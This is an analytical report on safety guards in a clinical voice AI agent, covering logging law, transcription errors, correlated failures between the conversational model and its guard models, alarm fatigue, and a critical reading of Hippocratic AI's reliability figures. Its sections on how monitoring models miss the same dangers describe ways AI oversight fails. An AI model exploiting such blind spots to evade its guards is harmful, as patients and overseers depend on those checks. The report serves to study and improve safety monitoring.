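Published work gives little idea of how much supervision happens in practice. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of AI agents that support cancer patients, found some form of human oversight in 15 of 24 reports. It notes that these include reports where people only helped to develop or check the content, so the number of clinically monitored systems may be much lower.

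### What the law requires

US law requires logs but doesn't specify what they must contain. Under the HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*), healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them must have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique identifier and protect the data from improper alteration. The rule doesn't mention scores, thresholds or model versions. A hospital could comply by logging who opened a transcript, without recording why a guard agent didn't intervene.

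FindLaw's *§ 45.164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* sets a six-year retention period for the documentation that the Security Rule requires, but sets no period for call recordings. The health department proposed changes to the Security Rule in 2025 but has delayed the final version until July 2027, according to Mondaq's *HHS-OCR (Again) Delays Issuance Of Final HIPAA Privacy And Security Rules*.

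The EU's AI Act is closer to what a guard log needs. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. But the article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so a voice agent's developer would have to decide which events to record.

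These duties haven't started yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Medical devices fall under the later date, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether a new guard or conversational model counts as a significant change could matter a great deal for products that developers update every few months.

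### Full logs and the patient's privacy

The most useful log for a reviewer is also the most intrusive for the patient, since it holds her voice, her remark about not going on, and perhaps her husband talking in the background. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, explained in HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, requires organisations to limit unnecessary access to and disclosure of health information. HHS's *Minimum necessary* page adds that access within an organisation should depend on what each person's role requires. A final rule of November 2026 changed other parts of the Privacy Rule, but the department dropped a proposed exception to this standard for disclosures to coordinate a patient's care. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that public comments had persuaded the department that the exception would erode patients' confidence in the privacy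 of their information.

Splitting the log eases the conflict. An engineer investigating timeouts needs scores, versions and delays, but not the patient's words. A clinician judging whether the guard missed something needs the transcript and often the audio. The system can store the transcript and audio separately from the technical data, link the two by call number, and record who opens the transcript or audio.

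Deciding when to delete recordings is harder. Deleting the audio of unflagged calls after a few days protects the privacy of the most patients, because nearly all calls are unflagged and harmless, but it also destroys the evidence of every problem the guard missed. A hospital could draw its random sample first, keep those calls until clinicians have reviewed them, and delete the rest on schedule. If a patient outside the sample came to harm a month later, the hospital would still have the guard's scores but no recording to check them against.

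## How do guards fail, and do they fail together?

A guard can miss a danger, flag a harmless remark or answer too late. Running several safeguards on the same call protects the patient only if they fail on different remarks. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. In a voice agent, the most likely source of such a failure is the transcript, because the conversational model and most guards depend on it.

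### One transcript for every component

In the 2024 version of Polaris, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, one speech recogniser supplies the text for the conversational model and all the specialist models. Suppose the agent in the invented call asks the woman with heart failure whether her cardiologist told her to take a second digoxin tablet. She says "no", but the recogniser transcribes it as "now". The conversational model may then treat the second tablet as a recent dose increase by her doctor, and the medication guard may accept it for the same reason. If so, the higher dose goes on the form, and the second pass after the call doesn't correct it because it uses the same transcript. Anyone who reviews the transcript without playing the audio will also miss the error.

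Developers usually measure transcription with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser replaced, dropped and added. On their company's medical test data, Mukherjee and colleagues report a word error rate of 15.69% for a commercial recogniser and 7.76% for the one they built for the 2026 version of Polaris. On general speech the two are almost level, at 6.47% and 5.92%. The new recogniser was trained on medication lists, clinical forms and noisy recordings, and it takes the preceding turns into account. On live calls, errors in medicines and numbers fell from 4.2% to 0.5%.

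Adding guards doesn't improve the transcript. In the company's main comparison, the medical recognition error rate is 7.3% for both the conversational model alone and the full system.

Word error rate counts every word equally, although some matter far more than others. *WER is Unaware* used patients' speech from 21 real calls that an AI agent made after cataract surgery and from 21 mock consultations. Two clinicians compared 298 remarks with the speech recognisers' transcripts and judged whether each difference would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other standard measures matched these judgements poorly. The clinicians at first agreed on only 79% of the comparisons, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error was harmless or minor.

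Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, deliberately changed words in transcripts and measured how often a voice agent still made the right tool call. Changing a number or a negation cut accuracy by 21.9 to 25.7 percentage points, while comparable changes to other words cut it by 1.4 to 2.9. A remark such as "I'm not taking two" contains both a negation and a number. Most errors do less damage, and many never reach the clinical record. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, four digital scribes transcribed simulated consultations with an average of 13.9 errors per transcript, but only 19.5% of those errors reached the finished note.

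The first of Polaris's two repairs for transcription errors is single-word correction, in which a second model checks a one-word answer against similar-sounding words. Mukherjee and colleagues credit this step with reducing single-word errors from 2.4% to 0.2%. But their table gives 2.4% for the commercial recogniser and 0.2% for their own, so part of the gain may come from the better recogniser. At these rates, on a call with 20 one-word answers and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong answer falls from 38% to 4%.

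The correction can also introduce errors, because context favours the expected answer. If the agent asks about pain and a patient who has seemed well says "five", the correction can change it to "fine", which fits the conversation better, and lose the pain score.

The other repair is the targeted clarification described earlier for drug names. The company's error rate for clarification and recovery is 7.8% for the conversational model alone and 2.0% for the full system. Clarification can't help when a wrong word looks right, as "now" does in the digoxin example.

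Much of the evidence for guards comes from tests on clean text, which leave out all of these errors. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a large drop in performance on speech recogniser output in a field where people also give critical instructions by voice. A language model's score, weighted by the consequences of its errors, fell from 0.45 on correct transcripts to between 0.04 and 0.07 on transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser.

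### Words that nobody said

A recogniser can also add words that nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a large version of Whisper on 42 clips of background noise from empty rooms. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model, so when the audio contains little evidence, it produces phrases that were common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching".

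Estimates of how often recognisers invent text vary with the audio and with what counts as invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% on another collection of sounds without speech. In Zolkepli's work, the recordings closest to patient calls are conference calls, where 0.39% of clips contained words during silence or a long run of repeats. That rate is much lower, but patients leave more silences than people on a business call. If the woman says nothing after a warning about digoxin and the recogniser writes "thank you", the log will show that she acknowledged it.

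*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) proposes a filter based on a list of Whisper's most common hallucinations, but it would also delete those words when a patient really said them. Polaris's recogniser uses the part of Whisper that processes sound but a different language model to write the text, so Whisper's hallucination rates may not apply to it.

### What a shared error does to the odds

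Suppose the conversational model and a guard each miss 5% of dangerous remarks when the transcript is correct. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose the recogniser garbles 2% of dangerous remarks so badly that neither component can detect the danger. The joint miss rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%,

which is nine times higher. In general, if transcription hides a share c of dangerous remarks, and the two components miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the rest, then

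joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂.

| Dangerous remarks hidden by transcription | Guards | Missed by the model and every guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.75% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 2 | 2.0% |

A second guard barely helps because it reads the same garbled words. Halving the transcription losses nearly halves the joint rate.

The 2% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Sharma (2025), in *5 Failure Modes That Make Voice Agents Unsafe in Clinical Settings*, reports that one customer's voice agent got about 2% of drug names wrong. He runs a company that tests voice agents, and he gives no details of the count. In his example, "oxycodone" becomes "my code", so a guard's rule about controlled drugs never fires. For suicide risk, 2% may be too low. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*,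 a review of clinical documentation, reports that recognisers in psychiatric settings missed about one in five terms related to depression and did even worse on statements about self-harm. Losing one term doesn't always hide the danger, but it is more likely to when a remark is indirect, because fewer of its words signal risk.

### Similar models and the same record

Guards can also miss the same remark when the transcript is perfect, because language models learn from overlapping text and developers often adapt several guards from one base model. If the conversational model misses 5% of remarks, and a guard misses half of those instead of 5% of them, both miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of all remarks. That is ten times the rate if their misses were independent.

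That much overlap is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language models screening the actions of AI agents each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. Both models missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When fixed rules were combined with one model, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected. A dose check written in ordinary code may therefore complement the conversational model better than another language model would, even if it misses more on its own.

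Other research finds that models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger guard should make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors the conversational model also makes.

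Giving the same model a different prompt seems to do little to make failures independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models, and prompt style made a negligible difference. Majority voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

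Majority voting is a poor way to combine several guards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safety system can make use of a single guard's warning because it doesn't have to settle on one answer. If one guard out of five detects a danger, the agent can ask a question, although this will also lead to many needless questions.

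The conversational model and the guards also share the patient's record. If it still lists an old digoxin dose, the model will tell the patient to take that dose and the medication guard will approve the advice. The error will affect every check of that drug on every call until somebody corrects the record. A transcription error usually affects only one remark, so the patient may reveal the danger later in the call.

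### Patients whose speech is transcribed worst

Speech recognisers work better for some patients than for others, so the joint miss rate varies too. Mukherjee and colleagues report that general Arabic recognisers often exceed a 30% word error rate on medicine names. Arabic dialects differ widely, and training recordings are scarce. Polaris runs several recognisers on Arabic medicine names and combines their outputs by vote, matching different spellings by how they sound. The company claims a substantial reduction in errors but doesn't give a figure.

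Switching languages during a call causes further mistakes. A recogniser set to English may write the Spanish "sí" as "C" or "see", so the patient's agreement is missing from the transcript. Patients who speak Spanish or Arabic often use English for numbers and medicines, the words a dose check needs most. Polaris tracks the language continuously and switches its recogniser, language model and voice together. In one outreach call, the agent introduced itself in English, the patient replied in Spanish, and the system completed the call in Spanish.

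Recognition accuracy also varies widely among English speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a US home care study in which Amazon's general recogniser had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that all four recognisers in a comparison of this kind did significantly worse for Black patients. The gaps were largest in emotional and social language, which a suicide guard depends on.

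Independent results from patients' phone calls are scarce. Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, examined 4,002 utterances from home-care recordings that included phone calls with research staff as well as visits. Staff rated the two kinds of recording as similarly clear. This is mildly reassuring about phone audio, but a speech recogniser can fail on a recording that a person understands.

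Illness also changes speech. Zolkepli cites a study of people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. About 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, and inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses. *Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI* describes research in which people with various speech disorders had higher error rates in conversation than when reading aloud. A developer who tests only on read sentences will therefore overestimate how well the system works for these speakers in conversation. In the same research, adding conversations to the training data improved recognition markedly.

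An average can hide these differences. Suppose transcription errors conceal 2% of dangerous remarks for most patients but 6% for a group that makes up a tenth of calls. With the same model and guard as before, the joint miss rates are 2.2% and 6.2%, but the overall rate is 2.6%. The guard will appear to work equally well for both groups if the developer tests it on correct transcripts.

### When a correct flag doesn't help the patient

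A guard may recognise a danger but not change the call, because its result can arrive too late or the system may stop waiting and continue without it. The earlier estimate that at least one of thirty guards would overrun on 26% of turns assumed that they overrun independently, but guards that share servers tend to slow down together when those servers are busy. Overruns will then affect fewer turns, but on those turns the patient may have no working guard, and the call will still sound normal if the guards fail open.

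Delays can also cause errors in the next transcript. Sharma describes patients who fill a silence by repeating themselves or talking over the agent. Overlapping speech is harder to transcribe, and the system may replace a correct value with part of a repeated one. If a patient says "one in the morning" and then, over the agent's voice, "in the morning, one, not two", the system may record "two".

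A guard's hidden instruction works only if the conversational model follows it, so the guard depends on the component it is supposed to back up. If the guard misses 5% of dangers and the model ignores 5% of the guard's instructions, almost 10% of dangers (1 − 0.95²) get no response through this route. The failures that remained in the MindGuard simulations could have been missed dangers or ignored instructions. Developers can reduce failures from ignored instructions with ordinary code that plays approved wording or transfers the call if the agent hasn't asked the required question within two turns.

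Two guards can give instructions that are each reasonable but conflict. The medication guard may tell the model to correct the woman's digoxin dose while the role guard forbids individual medical advice. A compromise such as "please follow your doctor's instructions" obeys both but leaves her taking the second tablet, since she may think her doctor told her to. The developer has to decide in advance whether repeating the prescribed dose counts as advice.

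A language model may fail to detect conflicts in its instructions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined groups of models that discuss medical cases. In one case about the shape of a skull, two model "doctors" interpreted a finding as rotation to the right and a third interpreted it as rotation to the left. The review step treated the contradiction as a settled conclusion. A voice agent that combines several guards' findings in one prompt could make the same mistake.

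Instructions also become outdated when patients correct themselves. If the woman says, "Sorry, I meant the water pill," an instruction to discuss digoxin is now wrong, although it is only one turn old. Linking each instruction to the remark that prompted it would let the system cancel the instruction when the patient corrects the remark. Suicide alerts need an exception, because a patient who says "forget I said that" may still be at risk.

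### Alarms that staff stop believing

False alarms add to the nurse's workload and can also cause alarm fatigue. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, about one suicide alarm in eleven was correct, so the chance that the next 20 alarms are all false is about 16%. A nurse who has just dealt with 20 false alarms may handle the next alarm less carefully, which makes the nurse's errors depend on the guard's.

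It can even cancel out an improvement in the guard. Suppose a hospital lowers a guard's threshold, which raises sensitivity from 95% to 97% but triples the false alarms. If nurses then dismiss 5% of true alarms instead of 2%, the share of dangerous calls that get help falls from 93% to 92%. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would need to measure how its own nurses respond before choosing a threshold.

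Fewer alarms don't necessarily solve the problem. The fall in Polaris's escalation rate, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute partly to the danger of overwhelming staff, should leave nurses more time for each case. But if nurses rarely see a true alarm, they may still assume that the next one is false. Hospitals could run occasional test alarms, like fire drills, and measure how often nurses act on them. Each test takes time that a nurse may need elsewhere, though, and too many would add to the fatigue.

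### After an update

A guard can become less accurate even if nobody has changed it. Its transcripts may come from an updated speech recogniser, or a new conversational model may phrase questions differently and get different answers. A threshold chosen for the old system may then be wrong.

Zolkepli's comparison shows how an apparent improvement can do this. One modified version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for OpenAI's large version. However, it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. A developer who tested it only on silence would approve the update, but the transcript might then leave out a patient's "no, no, no", and every guard would miss her answer.

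Another modified version matched OpenAI's on an English test, with a word error rate of 3.5%, but an English-only test would not reveal its errors in other languages. Across 58 languages, its typical character error rate was 105%, compared with 7.5% for the original. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser can add text.

A speech recognizer can learn to ignore most silence and still transcribe most real speech. Zolkepli trained Whisper on silent clips and on recordings of people or synthetic voices saying the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of real phrases.

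After any update, a developer should replay the same recorded calls through the whole system and compare the guards' flags for each language and patient group. This requires keeping some audio, which adds to the privacy problem of full logs. Testing each component separately takes less work, but it won't show when a better speech recogniser has made an unchanged guard perform worse.

### Giving guards a second source

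The joint-failure calculation suggests changing the guard's input before adding another guard. Suppose the guard also receives the audio or a second transcript, and this source loses 30% of the dangerous remarks that the first transcript loses. In the example with 2% transcription losses, the joint miss rate then falls from 2.2% to about 0.9%.

A guard that processes audio directly does not have to rely on the transcript. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a system that combines scores from two models, one that scores sounds and voices and one that scores the transcript. On a patient call, such a guard might detect gasping that the transcript omits.

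Some evidence suggests that giving a model audio instead of a transcript helps in noise. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that a model given noisy Korean questions as audio did better than a speech recogniser followed by a similar language model. Changing the language model that followed the recogniser didn't help much with transcription errors, since different models lost about the same proportion of their performance.

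But audio models misinterpret speech too. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested agents that can listen and speak at the same time. Of 48 failures in realistic conditions on tasks the agents had completed with clean audio, 16 were transcription errors. False alarms are another problem, as the frustration study showed. Speed is a weaker argument for audio guards on patient calls than elsewhere. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) counts the 180 to 220 milliseconds needed for transcription as a delay in checking text, but the conversational model usually needs the transcript anyway.

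A second recogniser is simpler to add because existing text guards can read its output, but it needs to differ from the first. Zolkepli argues that recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts inherit its tendency to invent text, even when developers have filtered out the bad examples. And if all four recognisers in the home-care comparison did worse for Black patients, combining two of them may still protect those patients least.

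The system also can't treat every disagreement as a warning. If two recognisers had the medical error rates of 7.76% and 15.69%, and their errors were independent, at least one of them would make a mistake in about 92% of ten-word sentences. Comparing only medicines, numbers and negations would keep the number of questions manageable, but it would miss an indirect remark about suicide that contained none of these.

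It is easier to give guards different base models than different speech recognisers, but changing the model supplier alone may achieve little. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in another. Most of that agreement remained when the models came from different companies. Pairing a language model with fixed rules or arithmetic seems more useful, although those checks still need a correct transcript.

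Reading critical values back, as Polaris does for its forms, gives the patient a chance to correct the transcript. But in a near miss that Sharma describes, a patient confirmed the wrong drug name after a speech recogniser changed "Xanax", a sedative, to "Zantac", a stomach medicine. A pharmacist caught the error later. The agent's own speech can also be wrong, and *EVA-Bench* notes that a caller can't tell from context that a confirmation code is incorrect.

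A better check is to ask for something the first answer didn't contain. "What do you take it for?" would distinguish a sedative from a stomach medicine, and "How many tablets is that?" can reveal a wrong strength. At ten seconds per question, checking eight medicines adds more than a minute to the call. The agent could ask these questions only about drugs such as digoxin, for which a small error can be dangerous.

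For a few actions, the system can also fail closed, meaning it holds the action when it can't confirm that it's safe. It could hold a digoxin refill when the medication guard times out, when the two transcripts disagree about the drug, or when the patient's answer is still unclear after one question. This protects against silent failures only if the code that holds the order doesn't depend on the servers that have just failed. During an outage, all the held refills go to a pharmacist at the same time, so a hospital needs enough staff to review them before patients run out of medicine.

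## How reliable are guarded systems in tests and on real calls?

A hospital choosing a voice agent needs to know how often the whole system goes wrong, with its speech recognition, guards and nurses working together. Most of the available figures come from Hippocratic AI, which has tested Polaris with clinicians posing as patients and audited its calls to real patients. The company's headline result is that Polaris gives correct advice 99.9% of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on what the company counted, and its publications differ on this.

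### Clinicians posing as patients

For their 2024 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 US nurses and 130 physicians to play patients in complete conversations with Polaris and rate it on medical safety, clinical readiness, patient education, conversation quality and bedside manner. Overall, Polaris performed as well as human nurses.

In this design, unlike in an audit of real calls, a nurse who plans to mention a double dose knows what the agent should notice, so she can recognise a miss. But her medical safety rating is still subjective, and if she mentions nothing dangerous, the agent can get the top rating without detecting anything. She also knows which details matter clinically and may state them more clearly than a patient would.

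*Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance* describes a similar study, in which nearly 1,000 nurses acted out 30 scenarios in more than 20,000 interactions. Over 97% of ratings were top marks in each of five areas, including clinical accuracy. With so many top marks, the scale can't distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

Hippocratic AI's later validation counted errors instead. Mukherjee and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that 6,527 clinicians evaluated 306,965 interactions with four successive versions of the agent before it spoke to real patients. This was the three-tier review described earlier, in which the company's own nurses were the first to judge each flag. Reviewers graded errors from harmless to potentially fatal according to what they thought could have happened, since no real patient was at risk.

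| Grade | Early testing | Final version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | About 80% | 99.58% (99.53–99.63%) |
| Risk of minor harm | 1.89% | 0.08% (0.06–0.11%) |
| Risk of severe harm | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| Risk of death | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The early figures may not all come from the same version. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to questions or conversations, because in a press release about a patent, Hippocratic AI applies it to questions answered by the single-model prototypes, not to error-free conversations.

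The width of the intervals indicates roughly how many interactions tested the final version. For a share p of n independent interactions, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. With p = 99.58% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, n is about 64,000, so most of the 306,965 interactions tested earlier versions.

Finding no severe errors in 64,000 interactions is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 21,000 (one-sided 95% bound), or about 470 severe errors in ten million similar calls. The result therefore doesn't support the 2026 paper's claim that the risk of severe harm was completely eliminated. The rate on routine calls could be lower, because clinicians looking for faults probably raise more dangerous subjects than patients do.

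The intervals also leave out errors that nobody noticed and flags that the company's nurses wrongly rejected. Even if the process caught only half of all errors, the true error rate would be 0.84% instead of 0.42%, and more than 99% of the advice would still be correct. But the average could hide a serious weakness in handling something rare, such as indirect remarks about suicide.

### Different figures for the same validation

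The 2026 paper cites a preprint for these results, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, but the two don't agree.

| | Preprint abstract (2025) | Paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 5,969 | 6,294 |
| Physicians | 265 | 233 |
| Correct advice, Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Risk of severe harm, Polaris 1.0 | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Correct advice, final version tested | 99.38% | 99.58% in the text, 99.38% in a table |

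The two figures for the final version differ by 0.2 percentage points, four times the margin of error. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a later round of review or a revised version of the preprint. Evidently, the choice of which calls and flags to count affects the result more than chance does.

Sources also differ on whether the calls were real or simulated. Bhimani (2025) counts 307,038 unique calls in a Hippocratic AI post, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, which has the same title as the preprint. The company's research page, *Clinical Research*, describes them as real patient calls. Adams and colleagues (2025) describe them as simulated, which fits the 2026 paper's account of the method. They also caution that the findings are preliminary because the preprint had not been peer-reviewed.

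### What the guards appear to add

The 2026 paper's comparison of GPT-4o with Polaris's conversational model also includes the full system with its guards. The table gives the error rates from Mukherjee and colleagues for five of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o | Conversational model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab values and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medicines | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
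| Escalation to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Navigating automated phone menus | 49.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

If these figures are comparable, the guards cut escalation errors about a hundredfold and medication errors about three hundredfold. They make no difference to errors with phone menus. The clinical figures come from audits of live calls, but GPT-4o didn't conduct those calls. It presumably responded to conversations Polaris had already held, and the paper's account of its evaluation methods doesn't explain how.

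The three columns may also have different denominators. The full system's error rates for labs, medicines and escalation add up to 0.085%. This is close to the 0.10% of all connected calls on which the company found any error, so these rates are probably shares of connected calls. (A connected call is presumably one that somebody answered.)

The conversational model's 7.4% error rate for escalation is hard to interpret in the same way. As explained below, fewer than 1% of connected calls seem to have needed a human. If the model were wrong on 7.4% of all calls, most of those errors would have to be needless escalations. It seems more likely that 7.4% is a share of a smaller group, such as conversations where escalation was a real question.

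If so, the hundredfold improvement could come mostly from the choice of denominator. If escalation is a real question on 1% of calls, an error rate of 0.07% across all calls means errors on 7% of the relevant ones, almost the same as for the model without guards. If the question arises on 10% of calls, the full system is wrong on 0.7% of them, and the guards have reduced errors about tenfold. The published numbers are consistent with both cases and anything between them.

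The appointment figures have a related problem. Even without the scheduling verifier, the agent announced a non-existent appointment in only 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions. The comparison table, however, lists an error rate of 13.7% for the conversational model. Either the table also counts other booking mistakes, or most of the improvement came from something other than the verifier.

### An old baseline

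Mukherjee and colleagues chose GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because it was a common default on voice platforms. That is a fair reason for comparing it with products of that period, but the comparison doesn't show how much the same guards would add to a model from 2026.

Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* has since compared Polaris with newer models, including fast ones suited to phone calls and slower ones such as GPT 5.4 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists Polaris 5.0 with and without its guards but doesn't include a rival model with guards added, so a hospital still can't tell whether it would do as well with a newer general model and a few guards.

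In *Why a Frontier Model Isn’t Enough*, Parikh (2026), the company's chief product officer, argues that waiting for better models wouldn't help much. A model that is 98% accurate on each of ten steps in a call gets all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). He proposes dividing the work among models with narrow tasks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a chain of ten separate models. If each is 98% accurate, the chain is right only 82% of the time. Dividing the work helps if each narrow model becomes more accurate than the general one, or if one model catches another's errors. Parikh gives plausible reasons why this might happen but no figures comparing Polaris with current models. He also reports that the company's base models exceed 99% on many tasks before task-specific tuning. If other strong models can do the same, the guards have much less to correct than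 the GPT-4o figures suggest.

According to Parikh, the company found that asking a second model whether the first had made a mistake doesn't work, because the question is as hard as the original task and the error rate is the same. A check works if it turns the task into a narrow question of fact, or if it uses a stronger model with more time. The scheduling verifier has a narrow question to answer, which is whether an appointment exists. The suicide guard has to make a broader judgment, such as whether "not much point going on" calls for a nurse, so the verifier's success is little evidence that the guard is reliable.

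### What 99.9% is a share of

In the 2026 paper, Polaris 4 made no error on 99.9% of connected calls, and reviewers classed the errors on the other 0.1% as harmless. According to Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, clinicians made more than 725,000 test calls and scored every response. An accuracy of 99.9% is much harder to reach per call than per response. If 99.9% of responses are correct and errors are independent, a call with 40 responses has only a 96% chance of being free of errors. For 99.9% of such calls to be free of errors, the system could make only one mistake in about 40,000 responses.

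The company has also published the same score for different kinds of call. Hippocratic AI's home page, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, gives 99.90% for Polaris 6.0 under a heading about test calls by clinicians. The paper gives the same figure for Polaris 4 on connected calls. *Built For Trust* claims that live performance matches the simulated tests. The identical scores fit that claim, but they could also appear because the company carried over an old result or because both sets of reviewers missed the same kinds of error.

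It's also unclear who checked the live calls. According to a note in the paper, licensed physicians and nurses did the assessment. At ten minutes a call, reviewing all ten million calls would take more than 1.6 million hours, a year of full-time work for over 800 nurses. The 99.9% must therefore come from a sample, automated raters, or both. The paper's evaluation section doesn't give the number of clinical calls that people audited. At an error rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 calls would contain one error on average, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

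Many connected calls also give the system little opportunity to make a clinical mistake. In one programme at WellSpan Health, a US hospital group, the agent phoned patients whose mammograms were normal. It connected with 5,019 of them and completed the conversation with 2,734. The average conversation lasted 3.3 minutes. A hospital that wants the agent to spend 20 minutes asking a patient about digoxin needs to know the error rate for long clinical calls. If half of all connected calls never reach a clinical subject, the error rate on the others is twice the published one.

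Other results from live calls are encouraging, but they mostly measure whether patients take part. In a blood pressure monitoring programme, completed calls rose from 46.2% to 62.4% after a single welcome call from the agent. Ratings are less informative because patients who hang up early don't usually give one. Of 1,627 patients who agreed to coaching before a colonoscopy, 460 rated how likely they were to recommend the agent, giving an average of 8.65 out of 10.

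### The 81% score for human clinicians

The 2026 paper puts human clinicians well below every version of Polaris.

| | Correct | Wrong, no harm | Minor harm | Severe harm or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 4.0 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 1.0 | 93.23% | 4.55% | 1.83% | 0.38% |
| Human clinicians | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% |

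Mukherjee and colleagues describe the clinicians' tasks as equivalent to the agent's. They don't report how many clinicians took part, how many calls they made, what information they had, or whether the reviewers knew which calls had a human speaker. Without these details, readers can't conclude from the 81.16% that a patient is safer with Polaris than with a nurse.

The number is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 study, in which Polaris performed about as well as nurses. In the new table, even Polaris 1.0 scores twelve percentage points higher than human clinicians. One possible explanation is that the 2024 result came largely from ratings of conversations, while the new score depends more on recalling facts. In the earlier medicines tests, nurses recognised only 58% of excessive over-the-counter doses, while Polaris had tables of maximum doses. At work, a nurse could look up the dose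 or ask a pharmacist.

In the last column, the clinicians made no severe or fatal errors, whereas Polaris 1.0 did on 0.38% of occasions. The strength of this comparison also depends on the missing sample size. If reviewers assessed 500 human calls and found no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

### Fewer escalations

Polaris's escalation rate fell from 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August, as Polaris 4 replaced Polaris 3. Immediate transfers fell in almost the same proportion, from 1.22% to 0.26%. The company credits the system's follow-up questions.

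The paper doesn't give the share of misses in the 0.07% error rate for escalation, so readers can't use it to check that explanation. The table shows three possible breakdowns for 100,000 connected calls, of which Polaris escalated 770 and made an escalation error on 70.

| What the 70 errors were | Calls that needed a human | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needless escalations | 700 | 0 | 0% |
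| Half needless, half missed | 770 | 35 | 4.5% |
| All missed | 840 | 70 | 8.3% |

In the last case, an error rate of 0.07% means about one in twelve patients who needed a human didn't get one (0.07/0.84). The rate looks small because the denominator includes more than 99,000 calls that needed no intervention.

The June figures make the last case more likely. Polaris 3 had an escalation error rate of 0.32%. Even if all those errors were needless escalations, 3,080 of its 3,400 escalations per 100,000 calls would have been correct. In August, at most 840 calls per 100,000 needed a human, so the need for human help would have fallen by at least 73% in two months.

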